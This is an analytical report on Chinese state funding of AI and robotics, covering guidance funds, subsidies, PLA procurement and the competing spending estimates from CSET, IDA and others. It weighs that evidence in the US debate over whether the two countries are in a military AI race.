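# Chinese State Investment in AI and Robotics as Evidence in the Debate over a Military AI Race

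## What counts as state investment and what a military AI race would be

The Chinese government wants the country to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. It backs AI and robotics companies with research grants, investment funds, cheap credit, tax relief, discounted computing and orders from its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some of this support is publicly recorded, and officials and analysts in the United States use those records to argue over whether the two countries are in a military AI race. Some conclude that the United States must develop AI faster or keep China from getting advanced chips. Others think both countries would be safer if they held back.

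Talk of a race is already common in US policy. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives examples. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" when he ordered AI into a range of military systems.

### How public money reaches AI and robotics

No published Chinese account shows total state spending on industry. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, count 18 instruments of industrial policy. They note that China, unlike most members of the OECD group of mainly rich economies, publishes no detailed breakdown of its budget by economic function. It also does not tell the World Trade Organization how much its subsidies are worth. Outsiders therefore have only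 partial data series, which do not add up to a total.

| Route | Who runs it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Science ministry, National Natural Science Foundation of China, provinces | Yearly science budget; research spending by source of funds |
| Government guidance funds | Central ministries and local governments, with professional managers | Fund targets and commitments; little on the returns of single funds |
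| Local subsidies | Provinces and cities | Grants that stock-market companies report in their accounts |
| State banks | Large state-owned commercial banks, under central bank guidance | Lending by sector; little on single loans |
| Tax breaks | Finance ministry and tax administration | Rates and rules; analysts estimate the totals |
| Subsidised computing | Central and local government | Announcements of schemes |
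| Military purchasing | The PLA and state-owned defence groups | Unclassified requests for bids and contract awards |

Grants are the simplest form of state investment. The science and technology budget, which was 0.9 per cent of GDP in 2025, pays for laboratories, institutes and research programmes in every field, including AI.

Cash subsidies are harder to trace because many come from provinces and cities. Companies on China's stock exchanges must report the government grants they receive, and DiPippo and colleagues added up those reports for 5,377 firms. The total rose from about ¥80 billion in 2013 to about ¥240 billion in 2022, then fell to about ¥182 billion in 2025 as local budgets tightened. But these figures exclude companies that have not gone public, such as young robotics firms, and listed firms produced only about 9 per cent of China's value added in 2023.

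Government guidance funds are state-backed funds that take stakes in companies in priority sectors and try to attract other investors. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese policy towards the AI industry, mentions an $8.2 billion guidance fund for AI start-ups. Such a figure may be a target, a pledge or money that companies have received, and these amounts can differ several-fold.

The state can subsidise firms through tax breaks and cheap loans without handing over cash. Since 2023 all qualifying firms have been able to deduct 200 per cent of their research spending from taxable profit. At the standard 25 per cent tax rate, ¥100 of research cuts a firm's tax bill by ¥50 instead of ¥25, and the state forgoes the difference. The subsidy in a cheap loan is the extra interest the borrower would have paid at a market rate, which analysts have to estimate. DiPippo and colleagues cite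 an OECD estimate that this subsidy exceeded 2 per cent of revenue in 2023 for the Chinese firms in its sample, a higher ratio than in any other region surveyed.

Discounted computing is the form of state investment most specific to AI. The government is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, and companies can also get vouchers towards the cost of computing. These vouchers lower a company's bill, so they aren't included in a count of grants and fund stakes.

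The PLA publishes some of its tenders, which are requests for bids, and some award notices, which record who won. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The notices leave out classified contracts, so they almost certainly understate what the PLA buys.

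What counts as state investment is partly a matter of choice. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have invested tens of billions of dollars of their own money in AI. State bodies hold stakes of 1 to 2 per cent in both companies, with special rights that can include board seats and vetoes. These stakes give officials a say in how the companies behave, but they do not make the companies' spending public money. Conversely, the government pushes state-owned firms to try out newly developed Chinese equipment, and the firms bear part of the cost and risk, which never appears in a budget.

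Choices like these change the totals substantially. DiPippo and colleagues report two estimates for Chinese industrial policy of every kind. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated at least 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2019, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated roughly 4 per cent in 2023. Most of the gap arises because the IMF put a market value on cheap credit and land and assumed that unlisted firms receive support at the same rate as listed ones.

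China's central leadership sets priorities, but local governments do much of the spending and compete with one another, so the total does not reflect a single decision made in Beijing. In 2025 President Xi Jinping complained that officials everywhere were launching projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

### When civilian money is military money

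AI and robotics are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The software that lets a delivery drone recognise a doorway can help a military drone find a vehicle. China tries to exploit this overlap through military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation and military organisations into civilian work. Deng Xiaoping launched a forerunner in 1978, encouraging military-linked state firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Under Xi Jinping it has become a main part of defence policy, with reforms meant to let civilian companies compete for military contracts. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues judge that the goals have not changed.

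Intelligentization is the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into how it fights. Xi has urged the PLA to speed it up.

Nobody has shown that military-civil fusion works well enough to make every subsidy to a Chinese AI company a subsidy to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of the procurement reforms as mixed. They found many companies with no reported state ownership among the PLA's AI suppliers, but could not tell whether fusion policy had led those companies to supply the PLA.

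Suppose a city gives ¥10 million to a company that makes four-legged inspection robots. If the company sells only to power utilities, the grant is industrial policy. If a PLA unit later buys twenty of the robots, the purchase is military spending, and the grant made it cheaper by an amount that appears in neither the grant record nor the purchase record. If the city designed the grant to meet an army requirement, the grant was military spending from the start. Anyone classifying the grant therefore has to know who the company's customers are and what the city asked for.

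### Arms races and the "AI race"

International relations scholars define an arms race as a military build-up by rivals in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, uses a stricter definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under this definition, military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once, because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put the historical average growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 per cent. Scharre's classic examples are the naval race between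 Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Two armies that both adopt a new technology are therefore not yet in an arms race, even if each has the other in mind.

"The AI race" is a much less precise phrase. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five separate contests between the United States and China. For the military question, distinguishing three is enough.

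One race is commercial. Companies compete for customers, and countries compete for the growth that follows. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success in this race, and notes that the leading companies are not building weapons. Much of what Beijing says about AI concerns this race. By 2030 it wants AI to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. The last includes embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a machine such as a robot.

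The AI race can also mean the competition to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. This is largely an American preoccupation. Brookings puts the AI spending that four US companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, and finds that AGI is discussed less in China, with exceptions such as the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. The American interest rests on a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage over all others. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that competitors can copy AGI and noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Arbel and Tokson likewise see no finish line.

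The third is military, with the two armed forces competing to put AI into weapons, planning and supply. Only this one could be an arms race in Wallace's sense.

The three are easy to confuse. Anyone who expects AGI to bring military dominance will see a commercial data centre as a strategic asset. Companies have had reasons to encourage that view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. But a Chinese subsidy for factory robots is, on its face, evidence about commercial competition. Treating it as evidence of a military race requires further evidence, such as proof that the PLA buys the robots.

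### Does military AI spending fit the definition?

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on comparable capabilities and interdependent policy, but he objects that military spending on AI is too low for an arms race. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons. He also argues that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. He prefers the term "security competition", and warns that such a competition has its own dangers, such as armies fielding systems they have not properly tested. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and called the contest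 an "adoption competition".

The best reply is to keep his definition but look at growth in spending instead of share. Wallace measured total military spending, but Britain and Germany raced in warships, so it seems fair to apply his test to one class of arms. According to Transformer, the Defense Department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year before inflation, which is well above Wallace's threshold.

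The most recent request is far larger. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under threat of attack) in fiscal year 2027. A year earlier, it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a further $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Both sums are part of a $102.5 billion request for new technology and autonomous systems, about 7 per cent of the Pentagon's total request. That is ten times the share Scharre cited, although the category is much wider than AI research and much of the money would buy drones.

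This reply is incomplete because the $102.5 billion is only a request. The Senate committee's bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and the administration put the $102.5 billion in a separate $350 billion package. In November 2026, Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* described that package's prospects as tenuous, with control of Congress about to pass to the Democrats.

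The motive is mixed too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China as a threat alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea. The general who briefed reporters on the drone money cited the war in Ukraine.

An arms race also needs a second party. McFaul and colleagues found that the value of published AI-related PLA awards rose 12.5 per cent, from $163 million in the last eight months of 2023 to $183 million in the same months of 2024. Before adjusting for inflation, that growth is just above Wallace's threshold. But the sums are small and cover only the awards the PLA chose to publish.

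Military budgets may undercount investment in AI because private companies pay to develop it, and China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this more likely. But if all commercial AI investment counts as arming, every country with a software industry is in an arms race, and the term is no longer useful.

So Scharre's point about scale no longer holds for what the Pentagon wants to spend, though it may still hold for what Congress provides. Whether the two countries are in an arms race in Wallace's sense also depends on Chinese military spending on AI, for which there is no published total, and on how much each side is reacting to the other.

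### Four questions about Chinese spending

Arguments from Chinese investment to a military race often slide from one of these questions to another. Each needs its own evidence.

- How much does China spend? Budgets, fund announcements and company accounts all help. The answer depends heavily on whether the analyst counts pledges or payments, and on how he or she prices cheap loans.
- What does the money produce? RAND expects state support to speed up Chinese AI, but it credits private companies with most of the growth so far and finds waste, for instance in how AI chips are shared out among companies. A large outlay can buy little, and capability can grow without one.
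- How much of it serves the military? Contracts are the best public evidence, because they name the buyer. A company's sales to the PLA still do not show how much of an earlier civilian subsidy ended up in military use.
- What do Chinese leaders intend? Here the evidence is mostly plans, speeches and military writings. RAND's reading is that they want AI for economic development and for military strength. Spending totals alone can hardly separate the two aims, since a government with either one would fund many of the same companies.

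## Headline spending totals and attempts to check them against budgets

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, told an audience in Washington that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected the figure to grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. Her estimate became the most prominent one of Chinese AI spending, and many people took it for the Chinese government's research budget, though Jamieson had not said it was.

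Two groups of researchers later went through Chinese budgets and grant records to estimate state spending. One put government spending on AI research and development (R&D) at a few billion dollars in 2018. The other identified $138 million that was comparable with US figures, and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total. Both studies cover a period before ChatGPT, so they don't show current spending, but they are still the most careful public attempts to check the headline totals.

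### The $70 billion figure

Jamieson spoke of "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China". Read literally, that phrase covers purchases by companies and households as well as the government, and finished products as well as research. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that she gave the numbers to put China's ambition for a $150 billion domestic AI industry in perspective, and that target also measures the size of a market. Her estimation method is not public.

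Jamieson urged her audience to compare the $70 billion with American spending, and commentators did. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent on emerging technologies in fiscal year 2017, about a third of it on AI. A year later, Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman, writing in the Washington newspaper The Hill, compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI R&D in fiscal year 2020. They were comparing a whole country's purchases with one government department's research budget. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cite both articles and note that commentators frequently confuse Jamieson's figure with public R&D.

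Even people correcting the figure made the same mistake. Computing's *China is not dramatically outspending the US government on AI research* reports Jamieson as saying that China was spending tens of billions on AI research, but then quotes her talking about AI systems.

MIT Technology Review said the number "floats around Washington", called its origin "something of a mystery", and thought it had fed a fear of losing an AI arms race. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* observed that a lower figure would undercut some of the arguments for raising American AI investment. A month earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

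Both of Jamieson's numbers match earlier global forecasts. In September 2017 the market research firm IDC (2017) forecast that worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence systems" would total $12.0 billion that year. The bank Merrill Lynch expected a $70 billion market for AI analytics by 2020, according to MD+DI's *How the Robots Apocalypse Could Affect Medtech*. No published evidence connects either forecast to the Air Force, and the match may be a coincidence.

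Jamieson's estimates of China's AI spending are hard to reconcile with IDC's figures for the whole world. Her estimate of $12 billion for China in 2017 equals IDC's worldwide total for that year, which would leave no spending by any other country. Her $70 billion for China in 2020 exceeds the $57.6 billion that IDC expected the whole world to spend in 2021. The Air Force may have used a much broader definition of an AI system than IDC did, which would make its figure even less comparable with a research budget.

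### Tianjin's $15 billion fund

In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a ¥100 billion AI fund, worth about $15 billion. US federal agencies were then planning to spend nearly $1 billion a year on AI research outside defence, so Tianjin alone seemed to be spending about fifteen times as much.

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), explains why the comparison misled people. The American figure covered one year and left out state and city spending, while Tianjin's was a city's target with no yearly schedule. Tianjin had announced the money but had not spent it. Because this was a guidance fund, the companies it backed were as free to spend the money on marketing or cleaning as on research.

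The label "AI" was also imprecise. Colvin and colleagues found that the fund seemed to focus mostly on robotics, and that it reserved 30 per cent of its money for smart manufacturing. US budget officials would count little of that as AI.

A fund's announced total could be much larger than what the state spends through it each year. Acharya and Arnold report that most Chinese guidance funds expect to invest over periods of up to ten years, and that by late 2018 such funds had together raised no more than a third of their targets. If Tianjin's fund raised a third of its target and invested it over ten years, it would have had about $5 billion, or $500 million a year, and some of that would have been private money. Shanghai announced an AI fund with the same target as Tianjin's in September 2018, and it began operating a year later with a tenth of that amount.

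A comparison that counts such funds on the Chinese side should also count private investment in AI companies on the American side. Acharya and Arnold expected that comparison to favour the United States.

### An estimate from the 2018 accounts

China's Ministry of Finance publishes central and local government spending on science and technology, but does not list AI separately. Acharya and Arnold therefore estimated the share of each R&D budget line that went to AI and multiplied the line by that share. They based the shares on two grant programmes that publish project descriptions.

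| Type of spending | Total in 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | ¥64.9 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million |
| Civilian applied research and development | ¥371.8 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military R&D | 60% of ¥308.8 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

The first assumption is that the ministry's labels correspond to what other countries call R&D. Acharya and Arnold could check this for 2017, when the ministry reported a total of ¥396 billion and the National Bureau of Statistics reported ¥349 billion. That gap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

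For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched a database of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 grants worth 3.1 per cent of the money. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2 per cent for AI, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. Applying these shares to all basic research assumes that other funders divide their money among subjects in the same way. As a check, Acharya and Arnold found that 3.2 per cent of Chinese academic articles from 2018 had AI terms in the title or abstract. An error in the share would have little effect on the total, because basic research is a small part of it.

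Most of the estimate comes from the ¥371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development, which means turning known science into products and processes. Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI share from the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work on practical problems. They reviewed 40 calls for proposals from October 2018 to August 2019, covering 594 sub-projects. They counted 85 sub-projects as AI under a generous rule, which required the description of the sub-project or its programme to mention intelligence, "smart" systems, autonomy or robots. They counted 22 under a strict rule, which required explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method.

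The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. AI's share came to 3 per cent under the strict rule and 13 per cent under the generous one. They lowered the higher figure to 10 per cent because many of the projects counted only under the generous rule involved building hardware for robots, factories and infrastructure, perhaps with little new AI.

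This step assumes that each sub-project is either wholly about AI or not about AI at all, that proposals from late 2018 and 2019 resemble what the government paid for during 2018, and that calls worth ¥13.6 billion represent spending of ¥371.8 billion, about 27 times as much. Acharya and Arnold describe the last assumption as "admittedly crude".

The civilian estimate comes to between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion.

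China does not publish its military research budget, so Acharya and Arnold estimated it from unexplained science spending. The finance ministry reported ¥832.7 billion of science and technology spending in 2018 but itemised only ¥523.9 billion, leaving ¥308.8 billion unexplained. In 2014 Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had attributed undisclosed central government science spending to China's defence agencies and estimated that a little under 60 per cent of it was R&D. Following this approach, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the unexplained money was military and that 60 per cent of it was R&D, which gave about ¥185 billion of military R&D. They had no evidence that the military gave AI a larger or smaller share of its research money than civilian agencies did, so they assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of military R&D went to AI.

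The resulting $2.7 billion is an upper limit because it is based on the assumption that all the unexplained money was military, which Acharya and Arnold think highly unlikely. The $0.3 billion at the bottom of the range is based on the same assumption with a lower AI share, so it is not a true lower limit.

Local government spending is the weakest part of the military estimate. Sun and Cao wrote only about central spending, and just ¥88 billion of the unexplained money in 2018 was central. Provinces and cities, which do not run the PLA, spent the rest. Counting only central money lowers the upper limit to about $0.8 billion. Acharya and Arnold kept the local money in because Sun and Cao's figure for 2011 was already ¥105.9 billion, and they doubted that defence science spending had shrunk since then. But including all of it implies that military R&D grew by 17 per cent a year between 2011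 and 2018, compared with 12.7 per cent a year for the public R&D that China reported between 2011 and 2017. Acharya and Arnold found that growth plausible, though little else supports it.

Acharya and Arnold attach "very low certainty" to the total of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They ask readers not to cite the components separately, because they calculated them only as inputs to an order-of-magnitude estimate. They conclude with low to moderate confidence that China's government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI R&D in 2018, and at most something closer to $10 billion. They are more confident that it was not spending tens of billions a year.

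The second conclusion is much stronger than the first because it hardly depends on the AI shares. The R&D that the ministry itemised in 2018 came to $63 billion across all fields of science. Adding the full $27 billion of supposed military R&D brings the total to $90 billion. To reach $30 billion for AI, the government would have had to spend a third of its research money on one technology while also paying for aircraft, a space station, vaccines and other research. The alternative is that China was hiding most of its research spending. Acharya and Arnold think this unlikely because the government was pushing to raise R&D spending, which gave officials a reason to overstate it.

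These totals exclude money from guidance funds. Acharya and Arnold estimated it separately, at $2 billion to $8 billion for AI businesses in 2018, but they used very generous assumptions and suspected the real amount was lower.

#### Comparing the result with American spending

The United States planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion on military AI research in fiscal year 2020. As far as anyone could tell, the Chinese and US governments were spending roughly the same amount.

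MIT Technology Review took the comparison further, suggesting that the United States might be spending more than China on military AI, since most of China's AI money seemed to be going to civilian research and most of America's to defence. This could be true, but it depends on the military part of the estimate, which has the least evidence. The magazine later amended its article to state the claim more cautiously.

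American totals also depend on definitions. Transformer puts the Defense Department's 2021 request at roughly $800 million, a fifth of the $4 billion planned for the year before. The difference more likely reflects a change in what people were counting than an 80 per cent cut.

The Next Web (2019) objected to dividing the spending into civilian and military, arguing that "all AI is military AI". If so, the same is true of American research, and only the totals are worth comparing. Acharya and Arnold's totals for China were about equal to the American ones.

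### What counts as an AI project

Two months after Acharya and Arnold's study, Colvin and colleagues published one that asked a narrower question, which was what Chinese spending could fairly be compared with the US government's own figure for civilian AI research. To qualify, the money had to come from the central government, go mainly to AI and to R&D, and be more than an announcement. They applied these tests to four of the channels through which China competitively awards research and innovation funding.

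The National Natural Science Foundation, with $32 million of AI grants, passed every test. The National Key R&D Programs, with $24 million, passed only in part because some local governments also pay into them and the amounts are not in the records. A central government "megaproject" on AI added $82 million. Guidance funds failed because their money is not specifically for AI or research, and nobody could show how much of it they had spent.

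The three amounts add up to $138 million, about a fifth of the $654 million that US agencies requested for projects in the same category for fiscal year 2020. But the $138 million is a lower limit, because it leaves out defence, local programmes, and the regular funding of universities and institutes such as those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The largest amount is also the least certain, because the government had announced ¥870 million for the AI megaproject over several years without saying how it would divide the money among 16 research tasks. Colvin and colleagues judged that 10 of the tasks were mainly about AI and assumed each task would get an equal share.

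For the National Key R&D Programs, the IDA and CSET teams studied the same source of money and got very different answers.

| | Acharya and Arnold | Colvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 594 sub-projects open to proposals, October 2018 to August 2019 | 1,216 projects with awards from the 2018 round |
| Value | $2.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Rule for counting a project as AI | Keywords in the description | Keywords, then a judgement of the project's main subject |
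| AI spending | $62–267 million | $24 million |
| AI share | 3–13% | 0.7% |

The consultancy Development Solutions Europe made a third count, a rough estimate of $106 million, to show European researchers where they could apply for Chinese grants.

Colvin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their result and CSET's to the rule for counting a project as AI. They used the US government's rule, which assigns each computing research project to one of 11 categories. Robots count as robotics even if they use AI to see, and smart cities count as networked physical systems. The IDA team searched the Chinese project descriptions for AI-related words and found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions, they judged that only 11 were mainly about AI. Many projects used words like "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it. The team judged that another 33 projects,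 worth $92 million, belonged in other categories.

If Acharya and Arnold had used the same budget figures but taken 0.7 per cent for applied research and development and 1 per cent for basic research, their civilian estimate would have been about $0.5 billion instead of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

The narrow rule suits a comparison with the US civilian figure, because American officials used it to produce that figure. It is poorly suited to an argument about a military race, because it excludes work that a PLA planner would care about. The IDA team's version classifies research on drone swarms as networked physical systems and a single self-driving vehicle as robotics, so neither counts as AI. The generous rule includes both, but it also includes factory equipment that may have no connection with AI beyond the word "smart" in its description.

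Colvin and colleagues decided against estimating a national total. The National Natural Science Foundation and the National Key R&D Programs together accounted for only about 10 per cent of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018, and information about the other 90 per cent is harder to get. They also point out that both teams had looked at programmes already known to fund AI, so applying those programmes' AI shares to the rest of the spending could overstate the total.

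This is a fair criticism of Acharya and Arnold's range, which depends on that step. It is less of a problem for their case against the high figures. If programmes known for funding AI overstate its share, the true total is even lower, and the claim that China was spending tens of billions is even less plausible. The IDA team's caution matters most in deciding which government was spending more, because on CSET's estimate the two were close enough in 2018 that the answer depended on the counting rule.

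### Science budgets since 2025

China's public science spending has grown by about 45 per cent, before adjusting for inflation, since the year both teams studied. Several official totals now circulate, and they measure different things.

- China as a whole spent ¥3.93 trillion on R&D in 2025, or 2.8 per cent of GDP. Companies accounted for 77.4 per cent of it, according to ChinaTechNews' *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026).
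- Central and local government together spent ¥1.206 trillion on science and technology in 2025, by the finance ministry's count, which Liu, in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*, reports. The statistics bureau, using a different measure, puts it at ¥1.32 trillion. For 2026 the finance minister announced nearly ¥1.3 trillion, a rise of 7.1 per cent, as CGTN's *Finance minister* (2026) reports.
- The central government alone plans to spend ¥426 billion in 2026, a rise of 10 per cent. People's Daily Online's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026) adds that its money for basic research will rise by 16.3 per cent, while its money for applied research will fall by 13.3 per cent.
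- The National Natural Science Foundation has ¥41.86 billion for its grants in 2026, according to CGTN (2026).

None of these figures is for AI alone, though people still cite them as if they were. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists the whole 2025 science and technology budget, ¥1.24 trillion, under the heading "Government spending on AI". Even at 10 per cent of that budget, the highest share Acharya and Arnold used, AI spending would be ¥124 billion (about $18 billion).

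Budgeted amounts are also slightly higher than actual spending. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reports that the central government spent ¥387.7 billion on science and technology in 2025, 97.4 per cent of the amount budgeted.

Local governments provided 66.1 per cent of public science spending in 2025, according to the statistics bureau, so the central budget alone leaves out most of the money. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* notes that the central government's spending targets do not cover local budgets. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that the budget Beijing presented in March 2025 had no detailed national breakdown by category. Acharya and Arnold found such a breakdown in the accounts that the finance ministry publishes after the year ends, and worked from those.

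Nobody seems to have repeated Acharya and Arnold's method for a later year, although they said in 2019 that they planned to refine it. Repeating it would require new spending accounts and, above all, new estimates of AI's share of the spending. If R&D was the same proportion of public science spending in 2025 as in 2018, and AI's share of R&D had not changed, civilian AI R&D would come to between $2.5 billion and $8 billion. But AI's share has almost certainly risen. Acharya and Arnold found that the National Natural Science Foundation's AI grants had roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, well before the boom in large language models. If AI's share has doubled since 2018, the range becomes $5 billion to $17 billion. These ranges are only illustrative, but they show that the confident 2019 statement that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research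 needs a fresh check before anyone applies it to 2026.

### Recent estimates of state AI spending

The best-known recent estimates mostly cover data centres and chips. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would spend $84 billion to $98 billion on AI capital expenditure that year. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports that the bank expected $56 billion of this to come from government and $24 billion from internet companies.

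CSET's estimate of a few billion dollars for 2018 and the bank's forecast of $56 billion measure different things, so the gap of ten times or more between them doesn't show how much spending grew. Acharya and Arnold estimated spending on research, while the bank forecast spending on physical capacity, which a research budget mostly leaves out. At the exchange rate in Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025), $56 billion is about ¥400 billion, a third of all public spending on science and technology. If the forecast was right, much of that money presumably comes from other budgets.

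In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, ¥2 trillion ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres. *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that Chinese officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as the total investment that the building programme would lead to, which need not all be public money. Trivium China calls the sum "peanuts". It averages ¥400 billion (about $59 billion) a year, less than a tenth of what four American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. The plan was still unfinished in August, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

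One year of the data-centre plan thus comes to ¥400 billion, the same as Bank of America's figure for government spending in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, or the bank may have taken its figure from the officials' projection. If it did, there is only one estimate, and part of what the bank called government money could be private. An analyst should find out how the bank arrived at its number before citing both figures as independent evidence.

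It is uncertain whether the Chinese government now spends more on AI than the American government. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, judged in 2025 that China's government-led funding for AI likely exceeded that of the US federal and state governments combined, while American private investment was far larger than Chinese. The Pentagon has since requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which alone would come close to Bank of America's figure for the Chinese government if Congress provided it.

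The usual measure of American spending is also narrow. Bamboo Works cites Brookings data showing about $7.2 billion of federal AI contracts up to March 2026, and warns that this figure is not directly comparable with Chinese plans. Contracts are commitments to particular suppliers, whereas the ¥2 trillion is a projection.

Nearly all these comparisons omit tax relief, which is very large in China. Liu (2026), in *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%*, reports finance ministry data showing that tax and fee cuts and refunds to support technology and manufacturing totaled ¥1.91 trillion in the first half of 2026. That is more than the entire public science budget for the year. Most of it must go to firms unrelated to AI, and the ministry does not say how much AI companies receive.

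Another CSET study used PLA contracts to estimate military spending on AI separately, at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. The top of that range equals the upper limit that Acharya and Arnold calculated for military R&D. Their figure covered research and the later one covered purchases, so the match does not confirm either estimate.

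Investment funds are the other large item outside the science budget. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a New York Times report. That averages less than $8 billion a year. According to the same report, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Companies cannot yet have received most of that money.

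## State investment funds: money promised, raised and invested

China's government guidance funds have a combined target of about ¥13 trillion ($1.8 trillion), more than ten times what central and local government spent on science and technology in 2025. But investors have pledged only about half of that target, and companies have received less than investors pledged. The funds also back medicine, cars, green energy and other industries, and they invest over many years, so the amount that reaches AI companies in a year is probably about 1 per cent of the target, or less.

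### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund starts with money from a government budget. Guidelines from the General Office of the State Council (2025) allow governments to set up funds alone or with "social capital". This term covers any money from outside government budgets, including investments by state-owned companies and state banks. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, cite a 2016 audit of 235 funds in which private investors had supplied only 15 per cent of the capital.

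The money usually passes through several layers. A central "mother fund" invests in regional funds or sub-funds, and professional managers, some of them private, choose the companies. Li and Ban (2025) trace one such chain in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*. The finance ministry, a state development bank, state insurers, the state tobacco company and several local governments own a national fund for upgrading manufacturing. That fund supplied 29.93 per cent of the capital of a sub-fund in Sichuan province, which bought stakes in companies including a medical technology firm and a maker of smart meters. Rules generally limit a mother fund to 20 or 30 per cent of a sub-fund, although some cities allow 50 or even 60 per cent, so managers have to find other backers.

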